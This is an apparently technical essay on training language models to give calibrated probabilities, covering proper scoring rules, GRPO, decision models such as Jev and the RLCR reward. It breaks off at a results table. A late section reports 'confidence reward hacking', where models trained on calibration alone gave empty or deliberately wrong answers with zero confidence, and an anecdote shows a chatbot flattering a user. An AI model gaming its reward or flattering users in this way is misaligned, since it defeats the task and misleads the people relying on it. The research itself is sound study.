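Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, compared five proper scores as rewards. They trained OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B on 7,076 yes-or-no questions about news events and tested it on 965 others. Each reward was used with the same data and number of training steps. The five were the Brier score, the log score, the spherical score, which divides the probability c given to the actual outcome by √(c² + (1 − c)²), and two scores from the beta family. Beta(2,8) gives most weight to errors at low probabilities, and Beta(8,8) to errors near 0.5.

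| Reward | Brier score | Log loss | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.186 | 0.559 | 0.110 | 0.725 |
| Log | 0.165 | 0.513 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.519 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.527 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(2,8) | 0.168 | 0.522 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Beta(8,8) | 0.173 | 0.554 | 0.095 | 0.737 |

All five rewards improved the model's Brier score. For comparison, always forecasting 28.5%, the share of test events that happened, would score 0.204. Beta(8,8) did worst, which makes sense because it puts little weight on the low probabilities that suit most of these questions.

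The difference between the log and Brier rewards is harder to interpret. When Turtel and colleagues repeated both runs with three random seeds, the Brier reward's small advantage in Brier score and AUROC disappeared. The log reward still had a lower average ECE, 0.043 against 0.066, although its worst run had a higher ECE than the best Brier run. They also used a statistical model to split the forecast errors into bias, lack of information and random noise. The Brier-trained models used more information, while the log-trained models had less bias and noise. They clipped probabilities to between 0.001 and 0.999, which capped the log loss at 6.9, so the experiments did not test an unbounded reward.

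### Confidence stated after the answer

The most direct way to use a proper score is to have the model reason, answer, and then state its confidence as a probability. A verifier checks the answer, and the reward is the score of that probability against the verifier's result. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni et al., 2025) does this with the log score.

Suppose the model answers A to the bridge question and states 0.7 in half of its samples and 0.9 in the other half. On questions like this one, A is right seven times in ten, and each time the Brier reward is −0.01 for 0.9 and −0.09 for 0.7, so the overconfident number wins by 0.08. In the other three cases the rewards are −0.81 and −0.49, and 0.7 wins by 0.32. On average, 0.7 comes out ahead by

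0.3 × 0.32 − 0.7 × 0.08 = 0.04.

Training therefore moves towards the correct probability, even though seven in ten updates move away from it, because the other three are larger. Anything that evens out the sizes of the updates will prevent this.

The models tested in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) produced only a handful of distinct confidence values even after training, and most were too high. The paper replaces the written number with a differentiable readout, a probability computed inside the model. Training can then adjust that probability directly, without relying on the model to sample a better number.

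Another weakness is that the term p(1 − p) is zero whether an answer is certainly wrong or certainly right. If training can also change the answer, a reward for confidence alone can drive accuracy close to zero. Damani et al. (2026) therefore reward correctness and confidence together in *Beyond Binary Rewards*.

### A sampled option, minus its own probability

A model that chooses from a fixed list of options doesn't need to write a confidence at all. It can output a probability for each option, and these probabilities are its confidence. Gan, Lee and Kang (2026), in *SanSi*, trained such a model with a very simple reward. The model samples an option a from its own probabilities and receives

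r = d_a − p_a,

where d_a is 1 if the option is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p_a is the probability the model gave it. A right answer with a probability of 0.9 earns 0.1, and a wrong one earns −0.9.

This turns out to be the Brier score in disguise. Training treats r as a fixed number, so the expected policy gradient is a sum over the options k:

E[ r · ∇ log p_a ] = Σ p_k (d_k − p_k) ∇ log p_k = Σ (d_k − p_k) ∇p_k,

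because p_k ∇ log p_k equals ∇p_k. The Brier score for several options is Σ (p_k − d_k)², and its gradient is 2 Σ (p_k − d_k) ∇p_k. The expected policy gradient is −½ times this, so following it lowers the Brier score at half the rate. With the reward d_a alone, the gradient would be Σ d_k ∇p_k, which keeps pushing probability towards the right option however confident the model already is.

If the model in the bridge example gives A a probability of 0.9, A receives an average reward of 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2 and B receives 0.3 − 0.1 = +0.2, so training makes A less likely. When the probability of A is 0.7, both average rewards are zero and training no longer changes the probability on average.

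Gan and colleagues draw 32 options per question and subtract their average reward, as GRPO does, which multiplies the expected gradient by 31/32. Their reward is not a proper score. A model that gives A a probability of 0.7 gets an average reward of 0, while one that gives it 0.6 gets 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.02. A rising average reward is therefore poor evidence of better calibration. The derivation works only because training leaves out the effect of p_a on the reward.

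### When direct training is enough

This example doesn't require reinforcement learning if the developer knows the right option. The Brier score is a smooth function of the model's probabilities, so ordinary supervised training can compute its exact gradient. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) points out that supervised training reaches the same optimum as the sampled reward without its variance. Suppose A is right and the model gives it a probability of 0.9. Direct training raises A's logit, the raw score behind the probability, by 0.018 times the learning rate. Training on a single sampled option raises it by 0.01 times the learning rate nine times in ten and by 0.09 times the learning rate one time in ten, which averages to 0.018.

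Reinforcement learning is useful when the probability depends on sampled reasoning, because it can reinforce reasoning that tends to lead to better probabilities. It also helps when the outcome is known only for the option the model picked. For example, a company may learn whether a customer accepted its offer, but not whether they would have accepted a different one.

Gan and colleagues compared the two methods on their own model, which has 1.4 billion parameters and runs its layers eight times before producing an output. Both versions began with the same 200 steps of direct training. For the remaining 800 steps, one continued with direct training and the other switched to the sampled reward. The table gives averages over three runs on 10,027 test questions.

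| | Direct training | Sampled reward |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Unanswerable questions given a firm answer | 17.5% | 21.6% |

The sampled reward and direct training gave practically the same accuracy. The sampled reward gave a lower ECE in all three runs but was somewhat worse on questions that lacked the necessary evidence. I would not attribute the lower ECE to reinforcement learning, because direct training minimised the sum of the log loss and the Brier score, while the sampled reward is based on the Brier score alone. Removing the Brier score from direct training raised ECE to 0.104, so the log loss may well account for the gap. Direct training on the Brier score alone would settle whether it does.

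Fitting a temperature was simpler than either method and had a larger effect. Gan and colleagues used separate labelled questions to fit this single number, which makes all of a model's probabilities more or less extreme. It cut the ECE of the directly trained model from 0.093 to 0.026.

### Forecasts of events that later resolve

When a model forecasts whether an event will happen, its answer is just a probability, so the model can't improve its score by choosing an answer that is sure to be wrong.

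*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 with a Brier reward on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The prompt contained news headlines from before the forecast date. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each because on repeated passes it learned what had happened instead of how to predict. A second round added 100,000 questions that a language model had generated from news articles. All 1,265 test questions had forecast dates later than the last outcome in the training set.

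| Forecaster | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained with ReMax, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| Trained with GRPO without the standard deviation | 0.192 | 0.054 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

A model trained with ReMax, an algorithm that subtracts a learned baseline from the reward, made significantly more accurate forecasts than o1, a much larger model and one of the strongest at the time, although combining seven forecasts probably helped. The market was still much more accurate than the trained model. In a simulation with one-share bets on every question, the trained model would have earned $52 and o1 $39, so the trained model's forecasts apparently contained some information that the market prices didn't.

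More recent work uses larger models. *Future-as-Label* (Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-32B with proper scores on resolved events. The comparison of five scores used the same procedure for writing questions and hiding later news. Its results and those on Polymarket come from different questions, so they don't show which model forecasts better.

Singh, Reddy and Chopra (2026), in *Verifiable Rewards for Calibrated Probabilistic Forecasting*, are much less optimistic about rewarding single outcomes. They asked a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate each team's chance of winning American football games in progress. Training failed when the reward was based on each game's actual result. They attribute this to the noise of a single outcome and the damage the updates did to the model's reasoning.

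They changed the reward to use the win rate in past games from similar situations. If teams win 70% of the time from a given situation, a single result has a standard deviation of 0.46, while the win rate over 100 independent games has a standard deviation of only 0.046. They also avoided training on the reasoning, either by having the model predict without reasoning or by masking the reasoning tokens. When it predicted without reasoning, the model was as well calibrated as the betting market and better calibrated than a leading model without special training.

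That success is limited, because a simple table of win rates matched the Brier score of the trained model, as did the leading model. The trained model seems to have learned little beyond what was in the table. Averaging past results also works only if the situations are really alike. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey, notes that grouping situations by similarity leaves some noise in the reward.

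Rewarding single outcomes can work, since Turtel and colleagues improved calibration that way with five different scores. The football results may differ because a game supplies many training examples but only one final result, so the examples share the same luck, whereas news questions are more varied.

Another way to reduce noise is to reward agreement with a market price instead of the outcome. The forum post *we should be scaling rl on forecasting* reports that this made training more stable but also introduced the market's limits and biases, and its author later switched to real outcomes. This reward also gives a model little incentive to disagree with the market when the market is wrong. The form of the question also matters. *OpenForecaster* avoids relying on yes-or-no questions from prediction markets, partly because a model can easily guess the right outcome through bad reasoning,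 which then gets reinforced.

### How a proper reward can still produce overconfidence

A proper score guarantees that reporting the true probability has the highest expected reward. A training algorithm can undo this guarantee if it changes the rewards before using them, and standard GRPO does so when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

In the earlier example, the answer is right 70% of the time, and the stated probability is 0.7 in half of the samples and 0.9 in the other half. The table gives the advantage of the samples with a stated probability of 0.9.

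| Outcome | How often | Subtracting the mean only | Also dividing by the standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer is right | 70% | +0.04 | +1 |
| The answer is wrong | 30% | −0.16 | −1 |
| Average | | −0.02 | +0.40 |

If GRPO only subtracts the mean, training correctly favours 0.7. If it also divides by the standard deviation, the large penalty for a confident error counts no more than the small bonus for a confident success, so training reinforces whichever stated number scores higher more often. That is the higher of two numbers when the true probability is above one half, and the lower when it is below. This pushes the model towards 0 or 1, much as a correctness reward would.

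GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation does less harm in mathematics, because the right answer to a problem is always the same and the division then changes only the size of the updates. With chance outcomes, its effect depends on how the event turned out. Bereket and Leskovec identified this problem in 2025, using synthetic data and biological experiments. GRPO became overconfident about chance outcomes, while two algorithms that don't divide by the standard deviation stayed well calibrated. Removing the division from GRPO fixed the overconfidence.

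The Polymarket experiment had a similar result. With standard GRPO, 39.3% of forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 1. For example, the model gave a probability of zero that Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference. Without the division, 7.9% of forecasts were that extreme. Extreme forecasts aren't always overconfident, since some events are almost certain, but a probability of exactly zero is a mistake for an event that is merely unlikely. Removing the division also made the model mix English with Chinese and write gibberish. With penalties for such text and more training data, the gibberish became rarer and 13.1% of forecasts were extreme.

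A drift penalty can also preserve overconfidence, because it pulls the model back towards its starting probabilities. The 2026 comparison of scoring rules left out both the penalty and the division so that only the score would determine the best forecast.

Even an algorithm that optimizes the score exactly can produce a model that is overconfident on questions unlike those in its training set. The SanSi model had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.048 on new questions from its training sources and 0.149 on harder or reworded ones. Repeating training questions can also cause overconfidence. Once a model remembers that an event happened, it gets the best score on that question by answering with a probability of 1, and it may become equally certain about questions whose outcomes it can't know.

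### Decision models on sale

Since September 2026, companies have sold models whose main output is a set of probabilities. The first was Jev, which the start-up TypeSafe released in early access on September 15. A developer sends Jev data, such as an email, and one or more questions. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), a profile based largely on the company's own material, Jev can choose among named options, rate something against a rubric, or estimate the probability that a statement is true. TypeSafe's chief executive, Diogo Almeida, previously helped develop RLHF and InstructGPT at OpenAI.

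TypeSafe says it trains Jev with "reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions" (RLCD), and that answers assigned a probability of 80% should be right about 80% of the time. Antunes and colleagues note that it has published neither the method nor the architecture, so outsiders can't tell which score RLCD uses, how it handles the standard deviation, or whether it counts as a kind of RLVR. Gan and colleagues tested a reward that shows one way to get calibrated decisions from reinforcement learning, but TypeSafe may do something else.

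Similar models appeared within weeks, including OpenAI's Decisions API and several open models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) lists Laya, Tachyone, DeepOpen and OpenJev-RLCD, and describes OpenJev-RLCD as the first open implementation of RLCD. It can only be a reconstruction, since the original is secret. Another open model, Kev, copies Jev's interface but is trained with ordinary supervised learning, using the log loss.

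The email-security company Abnormal tested 40 models on 1,985 synthetic emails modelled on hard real cases. Jev was the best calibrated, with the Decisions API also among the best. Leading chat models ranked in the middle, even when the prompt asked for honest probabilities, and small open decision models ranked last. Despite its calibration, Jev was not the best detector. When at least 99% of flagged emails had to be real attacks, Jev was competitive only on price, while the Decisions API caught most of what one of the strongest chat models caught.

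Abnormal also fine-tuned the 4-billion-parameter version of Kev on 60,000 labelled examples, for about $200. The share of attacks the model caught at that level of precision rose from 7% to 66%, and its calibration went from among the worst to among the best. The model became worse at naming the type of attack, which the training data hadn't covered. This suggests that labelled examples from the relevant field can improve calibration as much as a special training method, at least on the questions they cover.

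Gan and colleagues ran Jev on their own 10,027 questions. It was right on 78.9% of them, more than any model they had trained, but its confidence was too high by about six percentage points on average. Its ECE was 0.066, close to the 0.069 of a much weaker model that was right on only 58.4%, so the two ECEs are little help in judging which model is more useful.

Jev did worse on unusual questions. When Gan and colleagues removed the evidence needed for an answer, Jev gave a firm answer 62.8% of the time. Their own model did so 17.5% of the time, but they had trained it to spread its probability evenly in such cases. They also gave Jev puzzles in which each person says whether another lies, and Jev had to work out whether the last person tells the truth. It solved every one-step puzzle, with an average confidence of 0.99. On puzzles with six or more steps, it was right 47.6% of the time, no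 better than guessing, but its average confidence had fallen only to 0.61.

The wording of a question can matter even more. Antunes and colleagues cite an independent comparison in which testers swapped the labels "yes" and "no" between the descriptions of two possible answers. The swap changed about half of Jev's answers, although the descriptions stayed the same. When two versions of the same question get contradictory answers, at least one of the answers must be wrong, even if the model is well calibrated on a test set with a single wording. In the same comparison, a classifier fine-tuned for each task was the most accurate model on almost every labeled benchmark.

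## Where the three signals overlap

At the AI Engineer World's Fair in 2026, TypeSafe's founder Diogo Almeida contrasted three ways of training a model after pretraining. According to AI Engineer's write-up of the talk, he said that RLHF targets human preference, RLVR targets verifiable correctness, and his company's method targets calibrated decisions. When an audience member asked whether this method was another form of RLVR, he said it was not. He disclosed no algorithm. The method's name, RLCD, came with the launch of Jev, which Almeida (2026) announced in *Introducing System One Models and Jev*. TypeSafe AI's home page shows RLHF, RLVR and RLCD as separate branches, with chat models under RLHF and reasoning models under RLVR.

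The three reward signals have different targets, but they can still share data, an algorithm and a source of truth. How much they differ depends on what supplies the truth, what gets scored and what the best policy does under each signal.

### One question under three rewards

In the bridge example, year A has a 0.7 probability of being right and year B has a 0.3 probability. Suppose the raters can't look up the year, and they choose a confident reply over a hedged one 80% of the time, whichever year it names. Under the Bradley-Terry model, confident replies score ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39 higher than hedged ones. The numbers below are average rewards. The calibration reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed, and a reply without a hedge counts as 100% confident.

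| | Preference | Correctness | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| What supplies the truth | Raters' choices | An answer key | An answer key |
| What is scored | The whole reply | The answer | The stated probability |
| "A" | 1.39 | 0.7 | −0.30 |
| "A, and I am about 70% sure" | 0 | 0.7 | −0.21 |
| "B" | 1.39 | 0.3 | −0.70 |
| "B, and I am about 30% sure" | 0 | 0.3 | −0.21 |
| What the best policy does | Names either year without a hedge | Answers A, with any confidence | Names either year with its true probability |

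Every column has a tie for first place. A plain "A" is among the best replies for preference and for correctness, and the hedged "A" is among the best for correctness and for calibration. No reply is best for both preference and calibration. Because the correctness reward is the same for both versions of "A", even a slight weight on one of the other rewards would decide between them. (The calibration column assumes that the model has to choose between A and B, since a year that is certainly wrong, stated with 0% confidence, would score 0 and beat them all.)

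Correctness and calibration have the same source of truth here but score different things. Preference and correctness have different sources, but both reward the model for bringing about an outcome, either a rater choosing its response or its answer matching the key. This suggests a different arrangement from Almeida's.

| | A rater chooses the reply | The answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| Training to make it happen | RLHF | RLVR |
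| Training to forecast it | Fitting the reward model | Calibration reward |

### The forecaster inside RLHF

Developers fit a reward model by log loss, which is a proper scoring rule, so a reward model is a probability forecaster. The best reward model gives the plain "A" an 80% chance of being chosen over the hedged "A", and this forecast is perfectly calibrated if raters keep choosing as they did. But it only predicts what raters will pick, and it contains no information about when the bridge opened. The second stage of RLHF then trains the policy to maximize the reward model's score, which is a different task from forecasting.

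Developers train and test a reward model on how well it predicts human choices, although their goal is a good policy. Lambert calls this an objective mismatch in *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training.

He also notes that people's preferences drift, depend on how a question is framed, and can form cycles when the choice is complex. A single score per reply can't represent a cycle. Suppose 60% of raters prefer reply X to Y, 60% prefer Y to Z, and 60% prefer Z to X. The scores with the lowest log loss are then all equal, so the reward model predicts an even split for every pair instead of 60/40, and more data wouldn't correct this.

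The same loss can also train a model to predict which answer is correct, if the pairs are labelled by correctness instead of human preference. Lambert points out that in mathematics a developer can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one and label the correct one as preferred. The gap between two scores then estimates how likely it is that the higher-scoring answer is the correct one. For A and B in the bridge example, the best gap is 0.85, which corresponds to a probability of 0.7. For instructions that code can check, a developer can prompt a model twice, with and without a requirement such as writing in lowercase, and label the answer that meets it as preferred. Lambert says that in such narrow domains these automatic pairs can work better than judgements of quality.

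In *Reinforcement Learning for Knowledge Awareness*, the blogger kalomaze treats Bradley-Terry modelling as a general way to define rewards from comparisons, and thinks recent work on reinforcement learning neglects it.

van Niekerk, Vukovic and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Training Large Language Models*, used the machinery of RLHF with neither raters nor an answer key. A frozen model writes several solutions to a problem, and the method ranks them by the model's confidence in each final answer. These rankings serve as synthetic preferences for ordinary preference training. Nothing outside the model supplies the truth, so if it is confidently wrong about the bridge, the training reinforces the error.

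Zhang (2026), in *What Is RLCD?*, a blog post from the week after Jev's launch, places RLCD in this family too. Zhang, a doctoral student at Fudan University, reads it as a calibrated extension of pairwise reward modelling, in which the Plackett-Luce model replaces Bradley-Terry. Plackett-Luce handles any number of options and gives option i the probability

exp(rᵢ) / Σ exp(rₖ), with the sum taken over all the options.

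With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. If A scores 0.85 and B scores 0, A has a probability of 0.70, and adding a third option that also scores 0 lowers it to 0.54. These probabilities are forecasts of whatever the training labels record, whether that is which option raters liked or which option was right. Zhang is interpreting the method from outside, so the post is evidence that the mathematics fits, not that TypeSafe uses it. Roitman also lists reward models and Jev-like engines as two families of models that turn an input into a decision without writing text.

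### One verdict, two ways to use it

A calibration reward needs an outcome, and usually a verifier supplies it. Let v be the verdict, 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let c be the stated confidence. Then

correctness reward = v, and calibration reward = −(c − v)².

The correctness and calibration rewards both depend on whether the answer is correct, which a developer can check with the same program and answer key. The calibration reward also depends on c, the model's stated probability that its answer is correct, and in this sense it extends reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

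*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) describes Eve-RLCD, one of the open imitations of Jev. Its reward differs from an ordinary correctness reward by only a subtraction. The developer trained a model with 0.6 billion parameters on labelled examples and then with reinforcement learning. In the second stage, the model samples an answer and receives feedback of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, as in RLVR. According to Antunes and colleagues, the reward is this feedback minus the probability that the model gave to the sampled answer, the same formula that Gan and colleagues used.

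A correctness reward is a degenerate scoring rule. It ignores the stated confidence, so every confidence report gets the same expected score, including the honest one. The rule is therefore proper, since no report beats the honest one in expectation. It is not strictly proper, because a strictly proper rule gives every other report a lower expected score.

Antunes and colleagues consider a different probability, the one with which the model samples each option. They write that a reward of 1 or 0 targets accuracy and is not a proper scoring rule, and they expect it to make a model overconfident. A correctness reward pushes the sampling probability of the likelier answer towards 1, so it isn't proper at all for this probability, and their statement is compatible with the earlier one, which is also correct. For a figure that the model writes after its answer, adding a Brier penalty of any size,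 as Damani et al. do, makes the honest figure the only one that maximises the expected reward.

### Human judgement inside the verifier

People are not confined to the RLHF column either. A program may apply the check, but someone has decided what it checks.

A correctness reward can depend on human opinion through the rule being checked, which hardly matters for arithmetic but matters more for a rubric. Antunes and colleagues designed a system that routes court communications and uses a written rule to set their urgency. A court order against the institution gets at least level 3, and a deadline in hours gets level 4. Code can apply this rule without mistakes, and a model can get a perfect correctness reward for following it, but the levels are still somebody's opinion of what is urgent. Antunes and colleagues warn that the system will follow the rubric even if it doesn't match how the office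 really works.

When a language model is the judge, the verdict is itself an opinion. Antunes and colleagues trained a first instance of their model on real legal documents of 28 types, using labels from a language-model classifier already in production. On 9,092 held-out documents, the new model agreed with the classifier 91.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.011. A simple word-count baseline agreed 90.2% of the time, with an ECE of 0.053. They call this agreement rather than accuracy. The calibration is likewise measured against the classifier's labels. If the classifier were right 90% of the time, whatever the document, a label to which the new model gave 95% probability would be right only about 86% of the time. The classifier also affected which documents were used, because the training excluded the 87% that it had marked as unknown.

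It isn't clear how TypeSafe determined the correct answers in Jev's training data. According to The Indian Express' *Meet Jev, the new AI model built to make decisions*, TypeSafe trained it entirely on synthetic data. The labels might come from code that chooses the right answer before generating the text, as in most of Antunes and colleagues' synthetic data, or from another model's output. An audit of the early evidence, *Typed Decision Models* (2026), reports that TypeSafe publishes no results on public benchmarks and instead compares Jev with the average answer of two frontier models. If Almeida is right that practically all widely used language models have been trained with RLHF, raters' preferences may well have some influence on that average.

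### Rewarding the probability of a reference answer

Some rewards lie between correctness and likelihood. They need a reference answer but no verifier, because they use the probability that the model itself gives to the reference. Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*, compared several of them. The model reads a prompt x and writes its reasoning z. Instead of letting it sample an answer, the procedure inserts the reference answer a* and computes either

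π(a* | x, z) or log π(a* | x, z).

The plain probability of the right answer, used as a reward, equals the correctness reward in expectation. If some reasoning leads to the right answer 20% of the time, the correctness reward for a sampled answer is 1 in 20% of cases and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.2. The probability reward is 0.2 every time, so it is less noisy.

Taking the logarithm of the probability reward changes the best policy. Suppose that after reasoning about the bridge, the model gives A probability q, and the reference is A in 70% of such questions. The expected probability reward is highest at q = 1, as with a correctness reward. The log-probability reward is the log score applied to the probability of the answer, so its expected value is highest at q = 0.7. One part of the gradient reinforces reasoning that makes the reference more likely, as reinforcement learning usually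 does, and the other part is ordinary supervised training on the reference.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues trained two models with 3 billion parameters on two sets of mathematics problems, MATH and DeepScaleR. The table gives accuracy when the model outputs its most likely answer, accuracy when it samples, and perplexity. Perplexity measures how improbable the reference answer is under the model. It is 1 if the model gives every token a probability of 1, and 2 if it gives every token a probability of one half.

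| Model and problems | Correctness reward | Probability reward | Log-probability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, MATH | 42.7%, 41.4%, 13.9 | 44.2%, 41.4%, 7.1 | 43.3%, 34.7%, 2.2 |
| Qwen, MATH | 55.9%, 55.4%, 8.3 | 56.5%, 53.3%, 5.9 | 56.8%, 44.2%, 1.6 |
| Llama, DeepScaleR | 28.6%, 28.5%, 16.9 | 31.8%, 28.5%, 10.3 | 32.4%, 18.0%, 2.3 |
| Qwen, DeepScaleR | 38.3%, 38.6%, 34.9 | 38.7%, 36.8%, 15.3 | 37.9%, 25.8%, 1.8 |

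The most likely answers are about equally accurate under all three rewards. Sampled answers are clearly worse after training on log-probability because, as in the bridge example, a model that keeps a probability of 0.7 for A sometimes samples the less likely year. The low perplexity shows that these models seldom rule out the right answer. But the table isn't a direct test of calibration, because Kwiatkowski and colleagues did not report ECE or AUROC, and perplexity is close to the quantity that the log-probability reward optimises.

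Plain probability stops working as a reward on long answers. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of 0.00003, which leaves almost nothing to reinforce, while its logarithm is a usable −10.5. On written proofs, the probability reward left the Llama model's perplexity unchanged at 3.62. The log-probability reward lowered it to 3.04, but so did supervised training without any reasoning. Under the log-probability reward, the reasoning had shrunk from 474 tokens to 9, so the method had in effect become supervised training. The reward also measures similarity to one particular text, so a valid proof by another route gets little credit.

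*GeneralThinker* (2026) also uses the log-probability reward, because a verifier's verdict provides so little information about each attempt. It keeps the reasoning before the model's final answer, replaces that answer with the correct one, and scores how probable the correct answer is.

### When all three favour the same reply

A good model asked for the capital of France can answer "Paris" with full confidence and get the highest reward from all three signals. This is possible because the question has a right answer, the verifier and the raters both recognise it, the raters prefer it to any wrong answer, and the model is certain. The response can also have the tone and length raters like without becoming less correct or less well calibrated.

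Some questions have no right answer. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each by a different model, and asks which is better. Raters can choose between them, but a correctness reward can't score the poems, and a calibration reward could only score a forecast of the raters' votes.

The verifier may be wrong where raters are right. Suppose the answer key mistakenly gives year B, but raters who live in the town remember the opening in year A. The preference signal therefore rewards A even though the verifier marks B as correct. After enough questions scored with this key, the model will also get the highest calibration reward by stating low confidence in A, even though A is true.

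Raters may prefer something false. Almeida describes a user who sent ChatGPT a recording of fart noises and asked for feedback on it as music. The model treated it as an eerie atmospheric piece. One anecdote can't show that preference training caused the reply, but plenty of people with a real composition would choose a flattering answer over a candid one, even if the flattering answer scored no better on a factual check.

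The last condition, certainty, fails in the bridge example. Claiming certainty lowers the expected Brier reward by (1 − p)², which is 0.09 at p = 0.7 but only 0.0025 at p = 0.95, while raters add the same 1.39 points for a confident tone in both cases. If raters valued honest doubt instead, "A, and I am about 70% sure" would be among the best replies in all three columns, as long as the model had to choose between the two years.

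### Is RLCD a kind of RLVR?

The case for treating the signals as different is that different models maximize them. Two developers could use the same questions, answer key and training algorithm, but if one rewarded correct answers and the other rewarded calibrated probabilities, the first would end up with a model that always answers A and the second with a model that gives A a probability of 0.7. A company that wants software to pass doubtful cases to a person needs the second model. This difference supports Almeida's view that the choice of target comes before the choice of training method.

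He also argues that the objective changes the interface, so RLHF, RLVR and his own method would each give developers a different interface. This is weaker evidence of a separate kind of training, since Kev has Jev's interface without any reinforcement learning. The interface can affect calibration even when the training is the same. *Typed Decision Models* cites a test on one task in which Jev was much better calibrated when testers asked for a separate probability for each option and rescaled the results than when they asked it to choose an option directly.

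*UniJev* (2026) finds that outsiders' open versions of RLCD differ in their reward, gradient estimation and supervision, so the name doesn't refer to a single algorithm. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* (2026) reports that one of them, Laya, combines supervised training with a policy gradient that compares attempts within a group, as GRPO does, and rewards them with proper scores. The choice of algorithm therefore doesn't separate the three signals. Antunes and colleagues even train their own model without reinforcement learning.

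Much of the dispute is about what "RLVR" means. If it covers any training whose reward comes from an automatic check, it includes training with a calibration reward based on a verifier's verdicts, and so includes Eve-RLCD. Lambert and colleagues introduced the term more narrowly, for training in which the verdict itself is the reward. Under that definition, training with a calibration reward isn't RLVR, and Almeida's answer could be right. It could also be right for a reason that TypeSafe hasn't published.

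Whether the separate target matters in practice is an empirical question. *From Retrieval to Typed Decisions* sensibly proposes that a calibration benefit claimed for a training objective must survive temperature scaling, which fits one number to a few labelled examples. If a model trained for correctness were as well calibrated after this step as one trained for calibration, a special reward would add little. The comparison should include AUROC, because with two options temperature scaling doesn't change the order of the confidences, so it can't help a model that is equally sure of its right and wrong answers. Yaldiz and colleagues' models were close to this condition before RLVR began, as they were nearly certain of almost every decision.

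## Rewarding correct answers and calibrated confidence together

A model rewarded only for calibration does best by answering wrongly on purpose. In the bridge example, giving a year that is certainly wrong and stating 0% confidence in it scores better than the honest reply "A, and I am about 70% sure" under both the Brier score and the log loss.

Damani et al. saw this happen when they took a Qwen2.5-7B model they had already trained with RLVR and continued its training with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, so its accuracy fell to zero while its Brier score and ECE became perfect. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, got the same result with a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. With either the Brier score or the log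 loss as the whole reward, it answered fewer than one question in a thousand correctly on each of their four datasets. They use the term "confidence reward hacking" for answering wrongly with low confidence because that earns more reward than an honest attempt. Abstaining also counts as hacking if the verifier marks it as wrong.

### Correctness minus squared error

The remedy that Damani et al. propose is to add the correctness reward back. Their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), uses

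R = v − (c − v)²,

where v is the verifier's verdict, 1 or 0, and c is the stated confidence. A right answer earns 1 − (1 − c)² and a wrong one earns −c². If the answer is right with probability p, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − p) − (c − p)² = p² − (c − p)².

When the model's stated confidence equals p, its probability of being right, the last term is zero and the expected reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

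| Reply to the bridge question | Brier reward alone | RLCR reward |
|---|---|---|
| "A", 70% sure | −0.21 | 0.49 |
| "A", 100% sure | −0.30 | 0.40 |
| "B", 30% sure | −0.21 | 0.09 |
| A year that is certainly wrong, 0% sure | 0 | 0 |

The balance between the two parts matters. If the squared error counts double, honest confidence earns

p − 2p(1 − p) = p(2p − 1),

which is negative whenever p is below 0.5. Take a hard question that the model would get right 30% of the time. Under RLCR, an honest attempt earns 0.3² = 0.09 and giving up earns 0, so the model should try. With the doubled penalty, the attempt earns 0.3 × (0.6 − 1) = −0.12, so the model should give up. Getting better at such questions doesn't help until the model passes 50%, since a success rate of 45% still earns −0.045.

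With a Brier penalty of weight k above 1, giving up yields a higher expected reward than trying when p is below 1 − 1/k, so the weight of 1 used in RLCR is the largest safe one. Log loss has no safe weight, because its penalty is unbounded and always outweighs the correctness reward when p is small enough. With log loss at a weight of 1, giving up yields the higher expected reward when p is below about 0.65.

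RLCR rewards every improvement in accuracy, but it gives larger rewards for improvements on questions the model is already likely to get right. Raising the chance of a right answer from 0.1 to 0.2 adds 0.03 to the expected reward, while raising it from 0.8 to 0.9 adds 0.17. A plain correctness reward adds 0.1 in both cases. RLCR therefore gives a model less incentive to improve on questions it rarely gets right.

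### RLCR compared with RLVR

Damani et al. had the model write its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with that answer, and finally a confidence between 0 and 1. They trained the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, using 32 responses per question, no drift penalty and no division by the standard deviation. They used 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, each of which requires facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but for two thirds of the questions, the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer them.

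The first three columns of results are for original HotpotQA questions with both paragraphs present. The last three are averages over six datasets on other subjects.

| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy elsewhere | ECE | AUROC |
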